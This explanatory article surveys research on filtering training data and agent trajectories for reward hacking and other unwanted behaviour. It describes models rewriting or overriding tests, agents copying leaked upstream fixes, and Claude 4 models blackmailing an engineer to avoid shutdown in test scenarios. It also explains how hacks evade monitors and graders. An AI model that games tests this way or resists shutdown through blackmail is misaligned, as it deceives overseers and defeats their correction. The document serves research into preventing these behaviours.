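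The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. An outcome filter kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned test, and about 1.2% of those were hacks. The filter could not catch them because a hack in this task passes the test by definition.

After supervised fine-tuning on this set, the students almost never cheated. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them further with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles. Without the contaminated fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had not taught the same model to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning, while two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

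Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned both a tendency to cheat and a method from the few hacks. It cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used, while a smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating by itself always changed the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests there, the share that an LLM judge classed as cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

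Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, keeping the size fixed to isolate the effect of the share of hacks. Cheating began later with 5% than with the higher shares. For the Llama model, the share changed only the timing, and cheating reached about 80% in every case. For the two Qwen models, the 5% set also led to less cheating by the end of training.

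The researchers also used the true reward to remove every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that removing a small number of bad examples can make a large difference, at least for this model. However, the filtering required an exact check of the true goal, which is available for arithmetic puzzles but not for most agent tasks. A developer who tested the contaminated student right after fine-tuning would also have seen nothing wrong.

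### Gradients as a third kind of filter

Rules and judges both work from what the trajectory contains. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose GRIFT, a filter that instead uses the model's internal response to the trajectory. It is meant for hacks that leave little trace in the text. In one of their tasks, the prompt for a maths problem contains the answer disguised as a problem ID, and the model can use that answer while writing a plausible derivation.

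GRIFT has five steps:

1. Find the five layers of the model whose internal representations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach small LoRA adapters to those layers and compute the gradient of the training loss on the response. This is the direction in which the adapters' weights would change if the model trained on it.
3. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
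4. Sort all the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and label one cluster as hacking and the other as clean.

If d_h and d_c are a response's squared distances from the hacking and clean centres, its hacking score is

S = e^(−d_h) / (e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_c))

In the experiments, strong language models did the reading in step 5, so a model's judgment still affects the filter, but only through 32 responses.

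To find out which maths and code responses were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the answer stayed correct. On code, GRIFT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was around 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer, scored about 60%, and an LLM judge scored about 10%. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so a current model might well do better.

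They then used GRIFT as a training filter. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on different subsets of these. The table shows percentage accuracy on the real task.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the stopping point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| More reinforcement learning, loophole open | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
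| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with no loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

The code result is the most interesting, because the other two selections left the model worse than before. On logic, GRIFT's lead over TRACE is only about seven questions out of 230. In maths, 88% of the responses that GRIFT kept passed the test with the altered hint, so about one in eight was still a hack. For TRACE, 71% passed. Training without the loophole gave much better results than filtering afterwards.

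GRIFT detects hacks less well once they make up more than 90% of the pool, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. A mixed pool of agent trajectories could also be a problem, because the two clusters will reflect the largest difference in the pool, which might be the programming language or the type of task. The 16 responses from each cluster would then probably include both honest and dishonest ones, so the developer would at least have a warning.

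### Dropping a hack and penalising it

Filtering may fail to prevent unwanted behaviour even when every label is correct. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will check the solution, and if the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. Without intervention, all ten training runs ended in hacking. When they used the true labels to drop every hack before it could affect the model, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

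The definition of a hack partly explains this. An attempt counted as a hack only if the model replaced the tests and its solution was also wrong. Attempts that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace tests.

Dropping an attempt also doesn't discourage it. In this set-up, an attempt earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above its group's average. Suppose a group of four attempts contains a hack and an honest solution that earn 3.5 each, and two failures that earn 0.5 each.

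| Treatment of the hack | Group average | Effect on the hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 above average, so it becomes more likely |
| Penalty of 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 below average, so it becomes less likely |
| Dropped | 1.5 (the other three) | No direct effect |

If the honest solution had also replaced the tests, dropping the hack would leave that solution 2.0 above the average. Training would then make everything in that attempt more likely, including replacing the tests.

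Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set always resembles the last row. Its loss includes only the trajectories the developer kept, so it never directly pushes the student away from the dropped ones. If the student already tends to cheat and the examples of cheating are removed, any change in that tendency depends on the remaining data. Penalties also have drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues penalised everything in failed attempts and got worse results than they would have by dropping those attempts.

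It may therefore be better to filter on the forbidden action than on whether it led to a false success. Ludwig and colleagues' rule drops any trajectory that edits the official test files, even if the agent also solved the issue. This discards some correct solutions, but it removes examples of the habit that Wong and colleagues' more precise label left in. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, that filtering out what a monitor detects can leave in what it misses.

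### Xiaomi's layers of auditing

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models with up to 1.02 trillion parameters, describes agents cheating on software issues in much the same way as FrogNano did on the Django task. The agents installed a newer release of the package and copied its fix, downloaded the project's latest source code, or looked up the original solution in the issue tracker.

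Xiaomi takes most of its measures before any trajectory exists. The developers delete build logs, caches and later Git commits that could reveal the solution, and they restrict network access. A "hack agent" then searches each environment for remaining leaks. It found many that hadn't come up in training, and the developers repeated the cleaning until it could find no more.

Xiaomi also uses a model to audit the tests. An agent attempts each coding task four times, and an auditing agent compares the patches, test results and full logs with the task's description. The tests may be too weak if the auditor considers a passing run wrong, or too strict if a failing run looks correct. The auditor mainly produces a list of tasks to review, so one mistaken verdict doesn't automatically put a bad trajectory into the training set.

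During reinforcement learning, the developers regularly audit trajectories offline and use what they find to fix the environments. A separate grader sets the reward of each confirmed hack to zero, and the system then recalculates the group's average. In the four-attempt example, the hack would then score 1.125 below the average. Confirmed hacks therefore stay in the data and count against the behaviour.

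Xiaomi also used hacks in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For each case, the model reflected on its faulty reasoning, rewrote the step, and continued the task properly. The corrected trajectory still shows what the mistake was. Xiaomi found that adding these examples improved the model's alignment. It's hard to tell how much each of these measures contributes because they all work together.

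### Harmful examples from a known source

Outside reward hacking, Rosser and Lee ran an unusually direct test of whether filtering changes behaviour, using OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They first mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so they knew which examples were harmful. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance.

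Each filter scored all 12,000 examples and removed the 6,000 with the highest scores. The LLM judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and the probe was a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The activation method compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each example with how it changed them on the test questions. EK-FAC used gradients to estimate each example's influence on the model.

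| Filter | Harmful examples found | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

Filtering with the judge worked as well as filtering with the true labels. The probe missed almost a quarter of the harmful examples, but filtering with it still removed most of the misalignment. EK-FAC found more harmful examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so a filter's effect also depends on which harmful examples it finds.

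The test was easier than most real filtering problems. Half of the data was harmful, and every filter removed exactly as many examples as were harmful, so nobody had to choose a threshold. The judge's 0% also comes from a test immediately after fine-tuning. The 163 examples the judge missed make up 2.7% of the remaining set, more than twice the share of hacks in Countdown-Code, where the students also looked clean until reinforcement learning began.

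### Behaviours that survived the filter

Rosser and Lee then applied the same kinds of filter to ordinary assistant habits. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the dataset that its developers had used, and chose seven behaviours that became more common:

- bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
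- politically liberal answers;
- answers favourable to the Chinese government;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing possibly harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained a new student. They compared this student with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each student's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

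For most behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% that ranked highest for that behaviour didn't make the student say it any less. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the student scored like the untuned model on everything else too.

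Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest made the student refuse less. Rosser and Lee also found that a student trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, but did when they added the top 25% of refusal examples to its data.

Two further experiments suggest that poor ranking isn't the whole explanation. The first removed every bold marker from the training data, which needs no ranking, and the students used bold in as many answers as before. In the second, students trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems still developed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, though they used bold text and validated feelings less.

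The earlier formula correctly gives the share of each kind of example in the training set after filtering. But using that share to predict the student's behaviour assumes that the student learns the behaviour from those examples, which seems to be wrong for most of these habits.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The fine-tuning data might teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, so no small part of the data is responsible. Or the model might already have the behaviours as part of an "assistant" character picked up earlier, and almost any assistant-like training brings out the whole character. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training had already included instruction-following examples and reasoning traces. When they started the untuned model's reasoning with the word "Okay", most of the behaviours moved towards the fine-tuned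 model's level. A clear gap remained for bold text and validating feelings, and refusal did not increase.

They also repeated some of the tests on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, which fits the second explanation. But that behaviour remains a puzzle. Another test indicated that the fine-tuning had really taught it, as with refusal, and yet in the main experiment removing examples reduced only refusal. (Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data is a different case, because the filter acts before the model has had a chance to learn it.)

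These results may not generalise far. To save compute, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on a small sample, and their student gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Students that scored lower on a behaviour were often less capable assistants in general, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The judge's prompt may also have been a poor fit for some behaviours. The researchers told the judge to look for deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning whatever the behaviour was, and those have little to do with formatting. A keyword rule that removed every example containing "your feelings are valid" would be a more direct test and need little compute. All the examples were conversations with an assistant, so the results might differ for agent trajectories.

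### Selecting good responses or changing them

Anthropic had a similar problem with more serious behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. In agent scenarios, the models therefore fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI might act in such a story. If so, filtering the fine-tuning data could not have removed the cause.

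Kutasov and colleagues first tried filtering. They generated many scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, had Claude respond, and used an LLM judge to keep only the responses in which it behaved well. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which normally predicts which answers people prefer, worked even less well. The researchers think this model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in these situations.

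They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt while Claude was responding, for example to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They removed those instructions before training and again kept only responses in which Claude behaved well. With the best instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

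Claude does the right thing in both sets, so a judge that checks only the action would accept either. The responses written with the extra instructions contain more explicit reasoning about why the unethical option is wrong, while the others often just do the task. A judge with a rubric for ethical reasoning might have picked out the better examples from the first pool, if there were enough of them, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't report such a test. The extra instructions, like those Gao and colleagues gave their teacher, could also produce good responses that were missing from the first pool.

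The clearest evidence for rewriting comes from a separate dataset of conversations in which the user has the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude first wrote a response under instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. It then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to match. Training on the rewritten responses brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite.

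| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| AI's dilemma, well-behaved responses selected | 15% |
| AI's dilemma, extra instructions and then selection | about 3% |
| User's dilemma, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| User's dilemma, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

Training on about 3 million tokens of the advice dataset matched the results of training on about 85 million tokens of the first kind of scenario. The model trained on the advice dataset also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment. The broader result matters because the first kind of scenario closely resembled the tests, and a model can learn to pass a familiar test without behaving differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often in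 unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

These are one company's results on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Still, the gap between 19% and 1% is hard to dismiss. The model that rewrote the dataset applied its own interpretation of a written standard, as a judge does, but that interpretation shaped every sentence of the response instead of only determining whether it was kept. Rewriting is therefore more powerful than filtering, and a faulty standard or a biased rewriter would do more harm.

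### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, a person could in principle point to the trajectories that show the unwanted behaviour. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A rule kept only plain lists, but students trained on them came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data. Vo and colleagues' owl experiment followed the same effect over ten generations.

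Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain it, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and let a small change Δ give the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

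ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with Δ:

Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative for any x. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, even though Δ concerned owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces J(x)ᵀ, and the result can be positive or negative.

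The proof covers a student that takes a single small training step to imitate the teacher's full output, whereas real students take many steps and train on sampled text. A filter that selects among the teacher's answers also changes what the student imitates, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to filtered data. The proof still explains why removing every mention of owls may not help.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about what drives the effect in practice. One view, based on the proof, is that it depends mainly on shared initialization, so a student from another model family should be fairly safe. Another is that the effect is partly an artefact of LoRA, which trains so few weights that a student may not be able to memorise thousands of arbitrary numbers. A broad shift towards the teacher could then be the easiest way to make the teacher's lists more probable. If this second view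 is right, the effect should weaken or disappear when the student trains all of its weights.

The third view involves steering vectors, fixed directions that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. A prompt about loving owls may shift the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student may learn to reproduce that shift. This would explain how a prompt can create a suitable teacher without changing the model's weights, a case the proof doesn't cover. It also fits Vo and colleagues' finding that the shift was still measurable inside tenth-generation students that had stopped mentioning owls.

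These views overlap. Shared initialization could matter because a steering vector from one model would mean little in a model with different internal representations, and LoRA could make the vector easier to learn. An experiment could separate the views by training students on the same lists, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning and starting from either the teacher's base model or a different one, then measuring the suspected direction in each student.

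The answer matters most to developers who use one model as both teacher and student, as in *daVinci-Agency*, or who train each new version on the previous version's trajectories, because their students share the teacher's initialization or something close to it. Switching to full fine-tuning would protect them only if the LoRA explanation is correct.

### When the teacher is the source of the bias

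Either kind of filter can remove a teacher's bias when it appears openly in some trajectories, as it did in the Countdown-Code hacks and the financial advice. A rule is better when a program can recognise the act itself, such as editing a test file, while a judge is more useful when recognising it takes some understanding, as with reckless advice. Even a few trajectories that the filter misses can matter, especially if reinforcement learning follows.

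Filtering can't help much when every trajectory carries a little of the bias. Suppose a coding teacher has acquired some unwanted preference, and each of its 10,000 trajectories moves the student slightly towards it, with no visible sign of the preference for a rule or an LLM judge to detect. A filter that keeps 5,000 of them may weaken the effect by halving the data, but keeping 5,000 at random would do the same. The developer would have to change the teacher or its instructions, replace some of its trajectories with another model's, or choose a student with a different base model.

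Using the teacher as its own judge could make this worse. The judge may share the bias and fail to flag it, much as Anthropic's preference model seems to have shared Claude's poor calibration. If some trajectories express the bias more strongly, the judge might even score them higher. A fixed rule would not favour those trajectories, but it would still let them through. A judge from another developer would catch only what is visible in them.

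## Combining rules with judges and checking the result

Filters can combine rules and judges in two ways. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on models for legal reasoning, describes screening, in which rules drop clear defects such as truncated or duplicated answers, and a language model then scores the remaining samples from 1 to 10 on several qualities. Any sample with a score below 7 is removed. In a cascade, rules flag suspicious items without dropping any, and a model reads only the flagged items and decides which to drop.

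Screening and cascades leave different rule errors uncorrected. In screening, the judge never reads the trajectories that the rules reject, so any good ones among them are lost. A cascade sends flagged trajectories to the judge, but a bad trajectory that no rule flags enters the training set without being read.

Developers mostly build cascades to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a language model label all of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) labels influencers' posts, using rules alone for 86% of them.

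### A blocklist followed by a classifier

One well-documented cascade filters pretraining documents rather than trajectories. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, even after someone fine-tunes them to recover it. As a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects in WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but harmless biology. Their filter works as follows:

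1. A program searches every document for 6,178 blocked terms and keeps any document with fewer than two.
2. Documents with two or more go to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents.
3. If any part of the document scores above a threshold, the filter removes it.

The blocklist sent the classifier 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% of those in the annealing data, a smaller, higher-quality mix used for the last stage of pretraining. In the annealing data, the classifier removed 4.96% of all documents, so it cleared nearly half of those the blocklist flagged. The whole filter used less than 1% of the training compute.

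Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, wrote the blocklist. It read 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, listed their technical terms, and checked each term again. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the unwanted papers. The search is a fixed program, but its terms reflect Llama's judgment about which words are suspicious. A random sample of the list includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". Anyone can read the list and delete such terms. However, Llama also labelled about 75,000 of the documents for training and testing the classifier, so the same misjudgment could affect both the blocklist and the classifier.

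On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but its accuracy was only 68.75% because it also flagged about half of the harmless ones. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test, accuracy fell to 54.73% because they took all of these pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged. Every harmless page therefore counted as an error, and the test also has no web pages that the blocklist missed. The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and recall on ordinary web pages could be lower. The team didn't measure either stage on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

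They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version of the data. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
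| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

All four filters removed much of the unwanted knowledge, and the differences between them are too small to show which removed the most. The second stage therefore kept many documents from being discarded, with no clear loss of safety. Using both stages in annealing also seems to have improved general knowledge, but most of that gain comes from one of the four tests, LAMBADA, and each filter had only one training run.

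The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted subjects, far more than models protected by other methods did, but they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge, which only a small subset of documents contains, and less well against tendencies such as toxicity. Their results may therefore not carry over to agents, because most defects in trajectories are habits rather than facts.

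### Two filters with a single stage

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tests both a single classifier and a two-step filter for removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On labelled documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, had the best F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and took little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

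Combining the two in a two-step filter worked less well than using the small model alone. Models trained on the two-step filter's output even did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labelled documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages. A judge can score highest in a test and still work poorly as a second stage, so it needs testing on the items it will receive in that role.

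Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of harmful material the classifier was meant to catch. This is evidence that the classifier had few false positives, but reading only flagged documents can't show what it missed.

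Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave, so they removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data. Their filter was a handwritten blocklist and used no model. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", are enough on their own to remove a document. Others count only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for the next stage.

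Tice and colleagues designed the list of terms to catch all 230 labelled examples of unwanted discussion while flagging less than 10% of the data. Since those examples guided the choice of terms, catching them all is weak evidence of high recall on new documents. The list also removed a report on a university discussion of military AI ethics and part of a podcast that advertised a networking course. They accept such losses in an experiment but consider the method unsuitable for production.

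The filter reduced the trained models' share of misaligned answers from 45% to 31% on one set of questions about how an AI should act, and from 40% to 22% on another. So filtering can change a model's tendencies as well as remove knowledge. But adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced these shares to 9% and 6% without any filtering. Adding the filter to this made little further difference. As with Anthropic's rewritten responses, adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

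### A cascade on 10,000 trajectories

Suppose a pool has 10,000 trajectories, 500 of them bad. The rules flag 90% of the bad ones (450) and 20% of the good ones (1,900), so 2,350 go to the judge. The judge removes 95% of the bad trajectories it reads (about 428) and 2% of the good ones (38). About 72 bad trajectories stay in the training set, 50 because the rules didn't flag them and about 22 because the judge cleared them.

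The same rules and judge give very different results in other arrangements.

| Design | Judge calls | Bad trajectories left | Good trajectories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0 | 50 | 1,900 |
| Cascade | 2,350 | about 72 | 38 |
| Judge reads everything | 10,000 | 25 | 190 |
| Screening: rules drop, judge reads the rest | 7,650 | 2 or 3 | 2,052 |

The cascade removes a trajectory only if both stages flag it, so its recall is the product of their recalls (0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%) and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates (0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%). It keeps nearly all the good trajectories but lets through more bad ones than either stage alone. In screening, either stage can remove a trajectory, so fewer bad ones get through but more good ones are lost. Screening suits defects harmful enough to justify losing about a fifth of the good data.

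How much the cascade saves depends on the price of each judge call. At the 13 cents per trajectory that Slinko and colleagues paid, judging every trajectory would cost about $1,320 and the cascade about $310. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging 1,000 coding sessions at PayPal cost only about $6.30, because a program first reduced each session to a short summary. At that price the cascade would save less than $50, which hardly justifies 47 more bad trajectories. It might still save time on a pool as large as PayPal's, where a full pass over about 148,000 sessions would take roughly 73 hours.

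The team therefore trained a small model to imitate the judge at about 1% of the cost. The two agreed on whether a session was coding work in 83–85% of 200 test sessions. With so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure is 77% to 88%. The original judge also supplied the test labels, so the test measures how well the small model imitates the judge, not whether its answers are correct. Still, a model this cheap could read every trajectory and replace keyword rules as the first stage.

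The first stage needs high recall because the judge can't recover anything that stage misses. Weng and colleagues also tested a simple rule that classed a session as coding if the agent had touched a recognised file type or used an editing tool. It found only 53% of the coding sessions. If the rules in the worked example caught only 53% of the bad trajectories, about 248 of them would remain, even with the same excellent judge.

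### When rules and judge make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. That is, the judge is equally likely to reject a bad trajectory whether or not the rules flagged it, and the same is true of a good trajectory. This assumption is often false, because text that matches a keyword list may also make a model more likely to reject the trajectory.

Across the whole pool, the judge would accept 25 bad trajectories and reject 190 good ones. The cascade's result depends on which trajectories the judge gets wrong.

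| Where the judge's errors fall | Bad trajectories left | Good trajectories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (independent errors) | about 72 | 38 |
| On trajectories the rules also get wrong | 50 | 190 |
| On trajectories the rules get right | 75 | 0 |

If both stages make the same mistakes, the cascade loses five times as many good trajectories as the simple calculation predicts. For example, both might object to an agent that reproduces a bug on purpose, because the output is full of errors. Shared misses do less damage in this design, and even seem to help, because the bad trajectories the judge would miss never reach it. In screening, shared misses would raise the number of bad trajectories left from 2 or 3 to 25.

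Shared misses also make the filter look better than it is. Suppose the developer checks the rules by having the judge read all 7,650 trajectories they passed. If the judge's errors are independent of the rules' errors, it finds 47 or 48 of the 50 bad ones. If all 25 of the judge's misses are among those 50, it finds only 25, and the developer concludes that the rules caught 95% of the bad trajectories when they actually caught 90%. Only a reviewer who makes different errors, usually a person, can find the other 25.

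Both kinds of shared error have occurred in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two-stage filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Both stages had flagged harmless text about a pandemic, although the classifier's very low threshold (a score of 0.0105 out of 1) made such mistakes more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shared miss. The company's training monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, but one it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the model grading the task also accepted it.

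The judge's error rates therefore need to be measured on the trajectories that the rules escalate. A judge with a 2% false-positive rate on a random sample of the pool may have a 10% rate on the escalated trajectories, as in the second row of the table.

### Building the filter step by step

Suppose a developer notices that the teacher sometimes deletes files it should have left alone. They could build a combined filter for these deletions in seven steps.

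1. **Name the defect.** "Careless work" is too vague. "The agent deleted a file that the task didn't require it to delete" is specific enough for two people to apply in the same way. A second defect needs its own definition and its own error rates.

2. **Use rules for whatever a program can compute.** A program can compare the files before and after the run and list every deletion. It should flag generously, because the judge can clear false alarms.

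3. **Ask the judge only what the rules leave open.** "Did the task require deleting this file? Quote the instruction or output that shows it" leaves much less room for the model's own preferences than "Is this a good trajectory?" The judge still needs calibrating against human labels, as described earlier, with enough of those labels on flagged trajectories.

4. **Choose a judge unrelated to the teacher and the student, and record its exact version and prompt.** When Weng and colleagues had two current models relabel 500 of PayPal's sessions, the two agreed with each other on 376. On those, their shared label matched the stored one only 101 times (27%). The stored labels came from a mix of models, and the models, prompts and categories had changed over time. The new labels may not all be right either, but a developer who can't tell which judge produced a label can't investigate the difference.

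5. **Read the disagreements.** Trajectories that the rules flag and the judge clears show which patterns in the rules are too broad. They may also show where the judge is too lenient. To find disagreements in the other direction, the developer has to run the judge on a random sample of unflagged trajectories.

6. **Audit random samples of what the filter kept and what it dropped.** In the worked example, the cascade drops about 466 trajectories, of which 38 are good, so a sample of 100 should contain about eight good ones. Comparing acceptance rates by teacher, length and task, as described earlier, can reveal whether the losses fall mostly on one group.

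7. **Train students on size-matched sets.** One set contains trajectories the filter kept, and the other contains the same number per task drawn at random from the whole pool.

The sample of unflagged trajectories in step 5 gives only a rough estimate of the rules' recall. In the worked example, 50 of the 7,650 unflagged trajectories are bad, so a sample of 300 would contain about two. Finding two is consistent with about 6 to 183 bad trajectories among all the unflagged ones, or a recall between 71% and 99%. If a filter already works fairly well, measuring its recall more precisely requires reading many more trajectories.

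For step 7, the pretraining projects matched their sets in different ways. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool, O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one pass over the filtered data, and Tice and colleagues filled the gaps with repeated documents. If the teacher can generate more trajectories, drawing from a larger pool is the best option, because repetition changes how often the student sees each example.

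This comparison tests only one filter, so it is smaller than the missing experiment on related and unrelated judges. A filter that removes less than 5% of the pool will hardly change a benchmark score, so the developer should also count how often each student deletes files unnecessarily. If one student does so in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%, the developer needs about 590 attempts from each to detect the difference four times out of five.

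### What a clean sample of 300 means

Suppose a developer reads 300 randomly chosen trajectories from the kept set and finds no defects. If the true share of bad trajectories is p, the chance of drawing n good ones in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the kept trajectories were bad, a random sample of 300 would contain no bad ones with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. A developer who finds no bad trajectories in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

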